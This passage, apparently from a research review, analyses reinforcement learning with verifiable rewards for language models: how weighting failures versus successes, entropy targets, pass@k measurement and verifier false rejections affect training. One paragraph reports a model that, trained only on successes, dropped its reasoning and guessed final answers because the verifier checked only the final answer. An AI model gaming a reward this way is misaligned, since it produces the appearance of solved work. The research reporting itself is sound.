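The chance that a group gives an update without including B is 40% for groups of two, 57% for four, 43% for eight and 19% for sixteen. Very small groups often give no update, and large ones usually include B. *When Sharpening Becomes Collapse* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2026) also traces the loss of valid alternatives to finite batches, which favor whatever the model happened to sample. In both accounts, larger groups or different prompt weights could protect rare answers without changing the balance between successes and failures.

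Too much focus on hard prompts can hurt results. Decugis and colleagues got the best results when the weight peaked at pass rates between 0.3 and 0.5. The Pass@8 method, which learns from a group of eight rollouts only when exactly one succeeds, scored below GRPO on LiveCodeBench. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, found that easy and medium problems gave the most stable gains, while overly hard ones led to faults such as repeated answers. In *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (Chen, He and Zhao, 2026), many hard problems stayed unsolved even though training included correct answers to them.

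Power α = 2 also did not help in every case. For the 7B model, it lowered pass@100 on both AIME tests. For the 32B model, it scored 0.8 points below GRPO on LiveCodeBench v6 at 100 attempts, and its pass@1 on AIME 2024 was 41.2%, compared with 58.4% for GRPO.

### FADE, a schedule for both weights

Since the best setting seemed to change during training, Decugis and colleagues proposed Focal Advantage with Dynamic Entropy (FADE), which adjusts α and δ as it goes. It keeps running averages of the pass rate p̂ and the entropy Ĥ, and sets

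α = clip(3(1 − p̂)/(2p̂), 1, 3)

δ = clip(1 + Ĥ − H*, 0.3, 1)

where H* is a target entropy that the trainer chooses. While the average pass rate is below one third, α is 3 and hard prompts count most. In groups of eight, a prompt with two successes then has nine times the total weight of a prompt with six. As the model improves, α falls, and at a pass rate of 60% it reaches 1, which removes the extra emphasis. Successes and failures have equal masses until entropy drops below the target. If it drops 0.5 below, δ is 0.5 and failures count double.

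FADE had the best pass@100 on LiveCodeBench v6 at both model sizes, with 68.2% against GRPO's 62.5% at 7B and 85.3% against 83.7% at 32B. Removing the adjustment of δ caused entropy to collapse, and removing the adjustment of α reduced the model's diversity. Replacing both adjustments with a fixed schedule also lowered pass@10 and pass@100.

The claim that FADE learns faster is less secure. Decugis and colleagues write that FADE reaches its best pass@1 20,000 steps before the best fixed method. They are comparing FADE's 30,000 steps on LiveCodeBench v5 with the 50,000 steps of Power α = 2. But another fixed method in the same table, which weights successes by q² and failures by p², took 20,000 steps to match FADE's pass@1 of 56.1%, and its pass@100 was half a point lower. For the 32B model, this method also scored 58.7% on AIME 2025 with one attempt, compared with 52.7% for FADE.

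FADE's own runs are evidence against the idea that a concentrated weight change means lost diversity. The table compares three targets for the 7B model, with the weights measured after 30,000 to 40,000 steps.

| Target entropy H* | Share of the change in the output head | Share of the head's change along one direction | AIME 2025, k=1 (%) | AIME 2025, k=100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 54% | 27.8 | 67.5 |
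| 1.0 | 67% | 88% | 28.6 | 68.3 |
| 1.3 | 73% | 91% | 31.3 | 70.7 |

As the target rose, the change became more concentrated and the model did better on a test outside its training data. That test had only 30 problems, so this doesn't prove that concentration helps. But in the recommended version, with a target of 1.0, the change was nearly as concentrated as in the failure-heavy runs, and the model still had the best pass@100 on LiveCodeBench v6.

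### Which errors training removes

Pass@1 and pass@k don't show which mistakes a model has stopped making. Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, splits the error rate of a single attempt into four layers:

- errors that a lower sampling temperature removes
- errors that majority voting removes, where the model answers many times and the most common answer wins
- errors that remain because the right answer appears but loses the vote
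- errors that remain because the right answer never appears

Almost all of the errors GRPO removed were of the two kinds that a lower temperature or a vote among sampled answers would also fix. Errors where the right answer appears but loses the vote became more common, and the share where it never appears did not change. A user who already samples many answers and takes a vote would therefore gain little from this training.

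Fan blames the training objective. Let s(a) be the share of rollouts that give answer a, and s* the share that give the right one. Pass@1 is simply s*, which equals

½[2s* − Σ s(a)²] + ½ Σ s(a)²

The bracket is a form of the Brier score, a standard grade for probabilistic predictions, arranged so that higher is better. The last sum is the chance that two rollouts give the same answer, right or wrong. If the right answer has a share of 0.3 and two wrong ones have 0.5 and 0.2, the bracket is 0.22 and the chance of agreement is 0.38. These average to 0.3, the right answer's share.

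This identity doesn't show that maximizing pass@1 strengthens a popular wrong answer. If each answer has its own logit, the average update in this example raises the right answer's logit by 0.21 and lowers the popular wrong answer's by 0.15 and the other wrong answer's by 0.06. The Brier part outweighs the push towards agreement. Popular wrong answers probably become more common because of what the model learns on other prompts. The model's most common answer is right on most prompts it can solve, and learning to give that answer more often there could carry over to prompts where its most common answer is wrong.

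*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) fits this reading. It studies training without an answer key, where answers are rewarded for matching the majority vote, and finds that the updates stay close to those from true labels. The two rewards differ only when the majority is wrong, and those mistakes are specific to each prompt, so they don't consistently push the model in the same wrong direction.

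Heavier penalties ought to help most on problems where the model sometimes gives the right answer but a wrong one wins the vote, because that wrong answer is penalized most often. Fan measured GRPO, so it is still unknown whether Weighted-REINFORCE or AsymGRPO would reduce the number of such problems.

The gains are uneven between problems too. Noukhovitch (2026), in *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, tracked results on the 30 problems of AIME 2025 while training Olmo 3 7B, an open model, on mathematics. Problems counted as hard if the model failed all 32 attempts before this training. The rest were split evenly into a medium group, with an average pass rate of 3.8%, and an easy group, with an average of 22.7%. Most of the improvement came from the easy group, and after training the model still failed all 32 attempts on most of the hard problems. Noukhovitch calls this the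 Matthew Effect, after the saying that the rich get richer.

Some of this follows from how training works. In the model of training that Heckel and colleagues use, Dr. GRPO's weighting makes a problem's pass rate grow in proportion to pq, the pass rate times the failure rate. A problem with a 22.7% pass rate then improves almost five times as fast as one at 3.8%, and one at exactly zero never improves. The AIME problems were used for testing, not training, so the calculation is only suggestive, but it points to prompt weights and the difficulty of finding a first success as the obstacles, and a heavier penalty on failures doesn't address either of them.

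More entropy doesn't necessarily help a model find its first right answer to a hard problem. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) studies problems on which ordinary on-policy training rarely finds one. According to a set of notes on the paper (*POPE Learning to Reason on Hard Problems via Privileged On Policy Exploration*), adding an entropy bonus and loosening the clipping each raised entropy greatly and made training unstable, but the models solved about as many problems as before.

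Other evidence suggests that training does not necessarily narrow the range of problems a model can solve. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, tracked OLMo-2-1B through 13 checkpoints on GSM8K. Pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and pass@256 rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They still conclude that the model learned no new reasoning, partly because simple probes of its internal state detected planted mistakes about equally well at every checkpoint.

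### What entropy and pass@k can measure

Entropy reflects differences in wording as well as method, so a model that phrases one algebraic solution in fifty ways has higher entropy than one that chooses between algebra and geometry but always words each the same way.

Pass@k is a better measure because it ignores variety that never leads to a right answer, but lucky guesses can raise it when k is large. *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (2026) points out that random guessing gives a pass@16 of about 99% on a benchmark of four-option multiple-choice questions about recognizing mock politeness. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would give a pass@256 of 23%. A model that can narrow the answer to 20 candidates and guesses among them has a pass@100 of 99.4%. Programs are much harder to guess, which is one reason to give the LiveCodeBench results more weight than the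 AIME results.

At large k, pass@k also depends almost entirely on problems the model hardly ever solves. Raising a problem's pass rate from 0 to 0.5% adds 39 points to its pass@100, while raising it from 10% to 90% adds almost nothing. Decugis and colleagues use the result that if the density of pass rates near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts shrinks as k^(−b). Halving that share takes twice as many attempts when b = 1 and four times as many when b = 0.5. In their runs, b fell during training under every method except those derived from pass@k.

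Small test sets add noise. *What Broke & Why* reports that pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633 after training and calls the answer decisive, concluding that reinforcement learning sharpens a model and does not expand what it can do. The test had only 30 problems, so the drop means the model solved 19 instead of 20.

Sampling temperature can also reverse a comparison. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) treats the pass rate on each question as a function P(τ) of the temperature τ, so pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − P(τ))ᵏ over the questions. Suppose a higher temperature lowers the pass rate on an easy question from 0.9 to 0.6 but raises it on a hard one from 0.001 to 0.01. Average pass@1 falls from 45% to 31%, while pass@100 rises from 55% to 82%, with no change to the model. If training acts partly like a lower temperature, as Fan's results suggest, testing every model at the same temperature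 will overstate how much variety is lost in training. This applies to the results of Zhu and colleagues and to those of Decugis and colleagues, who used a temperature of 1.0 for every model.

Even a perfect measurement of pass@k would not show how many methods a model has for solving a problem. A model that solves a problem with one method in 30% of its samples has the same pass@k, for every k, as a model that solves it with three different methods in 10% of its samples each. The two models are equally good for someone who only needs an answer that passes the verifier, but not for someone who wants a model to bring several approaches to a new problem, which is often what people mean by diversity.

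### An experiment that could settle the question

A decisive test would vary the weight of failures while keeping the average update on fresh rollouts fixed, which requires w_S + w_F to stay constant. With rewards of 1 and 0, baselines of 0, p, 0.75 and 1 all meet this requirement. They correspond, in order, to training on successes alone, Dr. GRPO, weighting failures three times as heavily as successes, and training on failures alone. Each setting would need several training runs at group sizes of 8 and 64, with both fresh rollouts and rollouts of a fixed age.

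Researchers should compare models at equal pass@1 as well as after equal numbers of steps, because a model that has learned less will usually have lost less diversity. They should choose the best temperature for each model and each k in pass@k using problems separate from those in the comparison. On problems with several known solutions, they should also count how many different methods the correct answers use.

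If heavier penalties only delay the narrowing, models with the same pass@1 will have the same pass@k and use the same number of methods, whatever their baseline. If heavier penalties help with groups of eight but not with groups of 64, that would point to sampling noise, and larger groups would be an alternative. If they help only with old rollouts, they would be working by pushing the model away from its earlier versions. The evidence for heavier penalties would be strongest if they still helped with large groups and fresh rollouts, and if they increased the number of methods as well as entropy.

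## Does the result hold across models, ratios and longer training?

Most of the evidence for amplifying failures comes from Qwen models that were already good at mathematics. In *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tang, Zhan and colleagues repeated the central experiment on three models, and training on failures alone worked on only one.

### Three models with one training recipe

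Tang and colleagues trained three models on successes alone, on failures alone, and on both with DAPO. The models were Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which Zhu and colleagues also used; Qwen3-8B-Base, a general model; and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen model that had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek R1's answers. Each run lasted 300 steps on mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty or entropy bonus.

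| Model | Successes only | Failures only | Both (DAPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reward rose, but less than with both | Reward rose, but less than with both; pass@32 stayed level with DAPO | Best result |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Reward fell sharply, then recovered as the model learned to guess | Reward fluctuated and the text became garbled | Improved |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning got worse | Reasoning got worse | Improved |

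Under positive-only training, Qwen3-8B-Base wrote shorter and shorter answers until it dropped its reasoning and gave only the final answer. The verifier checks only the final answer, so a correct guess received the same reward as a full solution. Under negative-only training, the same model kept shifting probability from its most likely tokens to others, some of them irrelevant, and eventually wrote nonsense.

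Tang and colleagues also tracked each model's accuracy on individual AIME problems, counting a change of more than 10 points as a gain or a loss. On the mathematics model, positive-only and negative-only training each produced more gains than losses. On Qwen3-8B-Base, positive-only training produced losses on most problems, and negative-only training left accuracy below 10% on most of them.

Two differences in setup could have made negative-only training look worse here than it did for Zhu and colleagues. First, Tang and colleagues made 16 updates per batch (batches of 512, mini-batches of 32), compared with four for Zhu and colleagues. The later updates therefore used older rollouts, on which negative-only training pushes the model away from its earlier version. Second, the runs were long. Their 300 steps came to 4,800 updates, and Zhu and colleagues' own negative-only runs declined after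 hundreds. But the mathematics model went through the same training without breaking down, so the choice of model must matter too.

Keeping a small weight on successes seems to prevent the damage. Weighted-REINFORCE, which gives successes a tenth of the weight of failures, beat DAPO on all three models, by an average of 0.8 to 1.2 points across five benchmarks. This supports Zhu and colleagues' practical recommendation more than it supports training on failures alone.

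### Sharpening and discovery

Tang and colleagues split rollouts into n-grams, or short runs of consecutive tokens, to see how training changes what a model writes. Sharpening is the share of a rollout's n-grams that had appeared in an earlier success, and discovery is the share that had not appeared in any earlier rollout. If 70 of a rollout's 100 n-grams appeared in earlier successes and 10 are new, its sharpening is 70% and its discovery is 10%. The remaining 20 appeared only in earlier failures.

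Positive-only training had the most sharpening and the least discovery, negative-only training had the reverse, and DAPO was in between. As training went on, sharpening rose and discovery fell. Part of this shift is automatic, because the stock of earlier rollouts keeps growing.

A new n-gram is also weak evidence of a new line of reasoning. Garbled text contains many new n-grams, so a model whose output is becoming incoherent can score well on discovery. The measure would be more informative if it counted only new n-grams in successful rollouts.

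### Llama and logic puzzles

Tang and colleagues' three models are all from the Qwen family. The main test outside that family is *Mirage or Method?*, in which Wu, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 300 steps on mathematics problems and, separately, on logic puzzles. The table shows percentage accuracy on MATH-500, the SynLogic puzzles and KOR-Bench's logic questions.

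| Model and training | MATH-500 | SynLogic | KOR-Bench logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, untrained | 40.8 | 1.5 | 8.0 |
| Qwen, DAPO | 71.0 | 42.6 | 46.4 |
| Qwen, failures only | 68.7 | 1.5 | 6.8 |
| Qwen, successes only | 70.3 | 24.8 | 31.2 |
| Llama, untrained | 32.5 | 0.8 | 28.8 |
| Llama, DAPO | 38.6 | 21.0 | 34.4 |
| Llama, failures only | 36.9 | 0.0 | 28.0 |
| Llama, successes only | 35.7 | 13.0 | 34.4 |

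On SynLogic, negative-only training improved neither model, while positive-only training achieved more than half of DAPO's gain. Entropy stayed higher under negative-only training on these puzzles too, but here higher entropy came with lower accuracy.

Wu and colleagues conclude that negative-only training works when a model is already suited to a task, which they judge by its pass@k before training. Their results only partly support this. They class Llama as poorly suited to mathematics, yet negative-only training raised its MATH-500 score by 4.4 points, compared with 6.1 for DAPO and less for positive-only training. On KOR-Bench's "operation" questions, which they consider Llama well suited to, negative-only training raised its score by only 6.8 points, compared with 15.6 for DAPO.

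The pass rate on the training problems may explain the results better. Wu and colleagues made their negative-only version by removing the successes from DAPO's update. If the failures kept their usual advantages, as the description implies, they supplied a fraction p of DAPO's average update on a prompt with pass rate p. At a pass rate of 1.5%, dropping the successes would therefore remove 98.5% of the average update. Adam can scale up what is left, but it also scales up the noise. The "operation" questions tested the models trained on puzzles, so the poor result on them may come from the puzzles' low pass rates.

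This also means the experiment doesn't exactly replicate Zhu and colleagues' method, which gives every failure a fixed penalty however rare successes are. A fixed penalty would make the update larger on hard prompts, but the model would probably still learn slowly on them because of the noise.

Another reason to test models outside the Qwen family is that Qwen may have seen the test problems. When Wu and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest exactly for 21% of them, compared with 4% for Llama.

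*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found that when Qwen models are trained with GRPO, learning to solve some problems makes right answers to others less likely. It found the same effect, called negative interference, in another Llama model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, so the loss of right answers isn't peculiar to Qwen. The effect was stronger in a 7B Qwen model than in a 1.5B one. The paper didn't test whether heavier penalties prevent this interference.

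### Comparing the preferred ratios

Tang and colleagues also multiplied the advantages of either successes or failures by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5 on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, leaving the other unchanged. Weighting successes more heavily made the training reward rise faster but lowered entropy and shortened answers, while weighting failures more heavily had the opposite effects.

The ratio of the two multipliers mattered more than their size. Doubling the weight on successes had much the same effect as halving the weight on failures, as one would expect with an Adam-type optimizer and no KL penalty. A success-to-failure ratio of 0.5 did best on the validation problems. However, the sweep used only the model that had coped with negative-only training, so the same ratio might not suit the other two models.

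Zhu and colleagues recommend a ratio of 0.1, and Shi and colleagues recommend amplifying successes by 3. These figures are not directly comparable, because Zhu and colleagues' ratio applies to rewards of +1 and −1, while Tang and colleagues' ratio multiplies advantages that already depend on the pass rate. The table shows the weight of one success divided by the weight of one failure on the same prompt.

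| Method | Pass rate 10% | Pass rate 50% | Pass rate 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO or Dr. GRPO | 9 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Zhu and colleagues, ratio of 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Tang and colleagues, ratio of 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| Sana and colleagues, failures times 0.6 | 15 | 1.7 | 0.19 |
| Arnal and colleagues, baseline lowered by 0.1 | 19 | 1.2 | 0.18 |
| Shi and colleagues, successes raised to 3 | 9 | 3 | 1 |

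On easy prompts, Zhu and colleagues' method treats failures almost exactly as GRPO does, and Tang and colleagues' preferred setting penalizes them more heavily. The methods differ mainly on hard prompts. At a pass rate of 10%, Weighted-REINFORCE gives a failure ten times the weight of a success, while every other method in the table gives a success at least 4.5 times the weight of a failure.

Sometimes a stated weight has no effect. *Beyond Variance* (2026) gives each failure a reward of −100 and each success +1, then normalizes the rewards within each group. If normalizing means subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, the 100 cancels and leaves the usual GRPO advantages. This would also explain why results barely changed across a broad range of penalties above about 50.

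A ratio of 0.2 did best in a sweep in a different setting. In *EAPO*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to answer open-ended medical questions, with continuous scores as rewards. They counted an answer as a success if it scored at least the group's average. The table shows ROUGE-L, which measures overlap in wording with a reference answer.

| Success-to-failure ratio | Success weight | Failure weight | ROUGE-L |
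|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.327 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.263 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.322 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.337 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 5 | 0.335 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.301 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.302 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.274 |

The two runs with a ratio of 0.2 have similar scores, which supports the result. But the score falls to 0.263 at a ratio of 0.05, while ratios of 0 and 0.1 both score above 0.32. There is no obvious reason why a slight weight on successes would do so much harm, so the dip may be chance. If it is, runs can differ by chance by more than the gap between the best ratio and GRPO.

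The sweep also leaves out scores from a language model judge. On another medical dataset, the judge's scores were 0.544 for negative-only training, 0.649 for GRPO and 0.783 for positive-only training. If the ratio had been chosen using such scores, it might have given successes more weight.

### Fading the weights during training

Tang and colleagues' own method, A3PO (Adaptive and Asymmetric token-level Advantage shaping for Policy Optimization), gives certain tokens extra weight early in training and then removes it. The tokens are the least likely fifth in each success and the most likely fifth in each failure. In their experiments, weighting either group more heavily kept entropy higher. At step s, A3PO multiplies the advantages of these tokens by

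max(2 − 0.005s, 1)

The multiplier starts at 2 and reaches 1 at step 200, so the last 100 steps are ordinary DAPO. The table shows average percent accuracy on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-8B-Base | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.0 | 42.5 | 58.9 |
| DAPO | 36.3 | 44.1 | 60.1 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | 37.4 | 45.3 | 60.9 |
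| A3PO | 40.4 | 48.7 | 63.4 |

The weights are faded because of a small numerical mismatch between the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them. Tang and colleagues found that including failures in training widened this mismatch, and that weighting them more heavily widened it further. They warn that keeping the uneven weights for too long can make performance collapse.

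Their ablation shows a milder effect. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the full method averaged 53.2% on three mathematics benchmarks. With constant extra weights, it averaged 51.8%, still well above DAPO's 48.3%. Any collapse must come after 300 steps or with larger weights.

A3PO is also weaker evidence for heavy penalties than it appears. The model is nearly certain of most of the likeliest fifth of tokens in a written solution. Penalties barely affect such tokens, so doubling the penalties changes little. The least likely fifth of tokens in a success produce most of its gradient, so doubling their weight nearly doubles the whole gradient. By this reasoning, A3PO starts out closer to a ratio of 2 than to 0.5.

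That account doesn't fit all of the ablation results. Weighting only the tokens in failures gave 50.8%, the same as weighting only the tokens in successes. Either more of the likely tokens are uncertain than expected, or part of the gain is due to chance.

Other schedules change the balance in the opposite direction. FADE raises the weight of failures when entropy falls below its target, and Decugis and colleagues advise emphasizing failures only late in training. Zeng and colleagues multiply the weight of successes by the ratio of current to initial entropy, so failures gain relative weight as entropy falls. No experiment compares these schedules with A3PO's on the same model.

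### Why the preferred ratios might differ

The starting pass rate is a likely cause. Wu and colleagues' results support this explanation for the two extremes, training on successes alone and training on failures alone, but it remains untested for the ratios in between. Testing it there would require a sweep with one model on training sets of different difficulty. Sana and colleagues got their best results by damping failures on a task with a 20% starting pass rate, which fits the explanation, but their results on number puzzles don't fit it.

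Some researchers prefer to weight successes more heavily than failures. The age of their data could explain this, but the lack of a correction for the change in probabilities may matter more. Arnal and colleagues and Shi and colleagues both trained on off-policy data without this correction. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, which includes it, did best when failures carried most of the weight. Shi and colleagues also varied the age of their data, with inconsistent results.

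Tang and colleagues tested the effect of the model most directly, because they kept the recipe nearly constant across three models. But the models differed in both starting pass rate and earlier training, and the comparison covered only the extremes. The effect of failures can also vary within a single model. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) measured how GRPO changed the likelihood of right answers, with and without the penalties on failures. The penalties often kept that likelihood lower, but on some questions it rose more with them.

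Run length is the best explanation for the disagreement over a ratio of 0.5. When Decugis and colleagues tested that ratio, its early lead over GRPO disappeared later in training. Tang and colleagues preferred it, but their runs lasted 300 steps and may have ended too early to show a similar decline. Running their sweep for longer would test this.

### Agent tasks

Tang and colleagues did not test agents, which act over many turns, for example by searching, running code or moving through a simulated house. Heckel and colleagues name agents as a subject for future work. Most of the available experiments with agents change something else as well as the weight of failures.

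*PGPO* (2026) reports the most dramatic result. On ALFWorld, the text-based household tasks, changing the reward for failure from 0 to −10 lowered a 1.5B Qwen model's success rate from 90.2% to 50.5%, and from 84.8% to 39.4% on unfamiliar tasks. The training method, GiGPO, combines an advantage for the whole episode with one for each step. Normalization cancels the change in the whole-episode advantage, just as it would cancel the −100 above, so the damage must come mainly from the per-step advantages.

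GiGPO discounts the final reward by 5% for every step that remains. With a failure reward of 0, every step of a failed episode gets 0. With a failure reward of −10, the last step gets −10, while the first step of a 50-step failure gets only −0.8. An action that leads to a long failure therefore scores higher than one that leads to a short failure from the same state. This is a good reason not to use large negative rewards in a method that discounts this way, but it doesn't show what happens when failures are only given more weight.

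*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) identifies a problem that heavier penalties would probably worsen. The training method balances positive and negative advantages over turns, but failed attempts can contain more tool-call tokens per turn than successful ones. Suppose successes contain 20 per turn and failures 30. If advantages total +1 for successes and −1 for failures, the net credit for tool tokens is 20 − 30 = −10, even if the mistakes lay outside the tool calls. Doubling the weight of failures would make it 20 − 60 = −40. In the paper's training runs, net credit for tool tokens was negative in most batches. Accuracy peaked and then fell below that of a comparison model without tools, and the trained model's tool calls failed more often.

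This is a reason to use a ratio above 1 when training agents, consistent with Shi and colleagues' results. But none of these experiments varies only the ratio on an agent task, and no one has published a replication of Zhu and colleagues' comparison on such tasks.

### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

The learning rate alone can decide whether training succeeds. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) trained a web agent at several learning rates. On tasks the agent had already mastered, moderate and high rates reduced its whole-task success to zero, while a low rate left it about where it started. On ten tasks with room for improvement, five of six configurations gained between 12 and 22 points. Comparing two failure weights at a single learning rate could therefore make a penalty look too heavy when the learning rate is actually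 too high. Each weighting needs its own learning-rate search, on tasks where the model can still improve.

The KL penalty coefficient should be the same in every run. In the studies above, it ranges from zero for Tang and colleagues to 0.01 in *PGPO*, and Zhu and colleagues used different values within one comparison.

Positive-only and negative-only runs use only part of each batch, and the code may average the loss over the remaining rollouts instead of the whole batch. If 90% of the rollouts succeed, each failure then counts ten times as much in negative-only training as it would in a whole-batch average. A fair test would also match the number of rollouts per update and divide the loss by the same total in every run.

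Reporting only the best checkpoint can inflate a method's score and hide a later collapse. Tang and colleagues tested each model every five steps, which gives 60 checkpoints, and reported the one with the best average on the same five benchmarks. If all 60 were equally good and their scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best would score about 1.2 points too high. That is as large as Weighted-REINFORCE's largest lead over DAPO. Real checkpoints resemble one another, so the bias is smaller, but it still favors methods whose scores fluctuate. A method that peaks early and then collapses also looks as good as one that stays at its peak. Researchers should choose checkpoints using separate problems and also report the final checkpoint's score.

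Models being compared should be trained at the same sampling temperature, and each should be tested at the temperature that works best for it. Tang and colleagues tested at 0.6 and Decugis and colleagues at 1.0, so their results on variety are not directly comparable.

Repeating the training runs is the requirement that takes the most compute. Tang and colleagues and *PGPO* report variation across repeated tests of a trained model, not across repeated training runs. Heckel and colleagues report that each of their runs took several hundred hours on an H100, a high-end Nvidia processor. At 300 hours per run, testing five ratios with five seeds each would take 7,500 hours for one model, not counting any search over learning rates.

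## Is a rare failure really a failure?

The case for heavily penalizing rare failures assumes that the verifier marked them correctly. Verifiers sometimes mark correct answers as failures (false rejections) and wrong answers as successes (false acceptances). On a prompt the model nearly always solves, even a low rate of false rejections can account for a large share of the recorded failures.

Suppose a verifier rejects 2% of correct answers and catches every wrong one. Out of 10,000 rollouts on a prompt with a true pass rate of 98%, 200 are wrong, and the verifier also rejects 196 of the 9,800 correct ones. Almost half of the failures are therefore correct answers. At a true pass rate of 50%, there are 5,000 wrong answers and only 100 false rejections, so the share is about 2%. In general, with a true pass rate t and a false-rejection rate f, the share of failures that are really correct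 is

tf / (tf + 1 − t)

| True pass rate | Correct answers among failures, f = 2% | Correct answers among failures, f = 14% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 12% |
| 90% | 15% | 56% |
| 98% | 49% | 87% |

GRPO gives a lone failure among 16 rollouts an advantage of −3.87, so it most heavily penalizes the failures that are most likely to be correct answers marked wrong.

Rare successes have the same problem when a verifier accepts wrong answers. If it accepts 10% of wrong answers and the model answers a prompt correctly 2% of the time, 83% of the accepted answers are wrong. GRPO and MaxRL both give rare successes large weights.

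### Error rates of current checkers

The 14% in the table comes from *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which tested three widely used rule-based checkers on answers to mathematics problems. When the checkers accepted an answer, it was correct more than 99% of the time. But they rejected 14% of correct answers on average, and 22% on a harder dataset. They also rejected correct answers more often when the answers came from stronger models. Training may therefore raise both the pass rate and the false-rejection rate, and either increase makes it more likely that a remaining failure is actually a correct answer.

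Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, measured the share of mislabeled failures directly. They took 226,000 answers that a common checker, Prime Verifier, had rejected, and found that two language models agreed that 38.5% were correct. A manual review of 200 of these found one mistake. False rejections also hid rare successes. Early in GRPO training, 50% of prompts had no correct answers according to the checker, but only 35% had none according to the language models. GRPO learns nothing from the other 15%, where the checker rejected every correct answer.

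When a checker rejects a correct answer, the cause is often trivial. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote known correct answers without changing their meaning and ran them through four checker configurations, which accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. With the default settings of one popular library, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the false rejections, so a period after a correct answer could get it marked wrong. Another configuration made the opposite error, accepting 10,001 in place of 10,000 because it allowed a relative error of 0.01%. Models don't produce all these variants equally often, so the percentages are not error rates for training.

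Other verifiers err differently. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, collected figures from 58 studies, including these three.

| Verifier | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker on MATH-500 | 10.4% | 0% |
| Language model as judge on MATH-500 | 16.2% | 33.6% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a learned reward model | 39.2% | 2.0% |

The 2% calculation assumes the same false-rejection rate on every prompt, which may be too high for easy ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without an answer key that rejected 49% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% on the easiest. At a true pass rate of 98%, a false-rejection rate of 0.6% would mean that 23% of the answers marked as failures were correct, compared with 49% at a rate of 2%.

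### What false rejections do to the update

Even when half the failures are mislabeled, the average update can still point in the right direction. If a verifier rejects a fraction f of correct answers and accepts a fraction a of wrong ones, both at random, the measured pass rate is

p = a + (1 − a − f)t

Its gradient is (1 − a − f)∇t, a constant times the gradient of the true pass rate. If f is 2% and a is zero, the average REINFORCE update is only 2% smaller than with a perfect verifier, whatever the pass rate.

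The main problem with false rejections is that they add noise to training. On a prompt the model always solves, GRPO makes no update if the verifier is perfect. But if the verifier rejects 2% of correct answers, 28% of groups of 16 contain at least one failure, and every update from those groups is noise. A rule that weights rare failures more heavily amplifies this noise.

False rejections also slow the removal of the last real errors. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) model GRPO training on a single prompt and find that learning succeeds whenever 1 − a − f is positive. With no false rejections, the remaining error rate eventually shrinks with the inverse square of the number of steps, so halving it takes about 1.4 times as many steps. With any false rejections, it shrinks with the inverse of the number of steps, so halving it takes twice as many. This happens because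 false rejections keep GRPO's divisor, the standard deviation, from approaching zero, so updates don't get their usual boost as the model nears mastery. False acceptances don't have this effect, because a model that is always right gives the verifier no wrong answers to accept.

Verifier errors are not independent in practice. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), Xin measured a correlation of 0.53 between verifier errors on the same prompt, across 24,998 groups of eight rollouts. Differences in prompt difficulty may explain part of this correlation. Clustering can make lone failures more trustworthy. If a checker rejects every correct answer on 2% of prompts and none elsewhere, a lone failure on a nearly solved prompt is never a false rejection. The affected prompts produce groups with no successes, which GRPO skips but Weighted-REINFORCE penalizes in full. However,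 the correlation was only 0.09 for answers with trailing whitespace, compared with 0.69 for answers containing square roots, so a checker can still wrongly reject a single rollout in a group because of simple formatting.

### When only the failures are certain

Unit tests have the opposite weakness, because a program that passes a few tests may still be wrong, while one that fails a valid test has a bug. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, call this one-sided verifiability and propose NOPO, a method that updates the model only on failures.

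NOPO limits how far it suppresses each failure. Let Δ be the change in a failure's log-probability relative to the starting model. The loss is

(2/β)·log(1 + exp(βΔ))

with β = 0.1. The resulting push on the failure's log-probability is 2/(1 + exp(−βΔ)), which is 1 for an unchanged answer and falls to 0.24 once its log-probability has dropped by 20. NOPO then multiplies the push by the share of the group's rollouts that the verifier did not refute. With two successes in a group of eight, each failure has a weight of 0.25, and a group with no successes has no effect.

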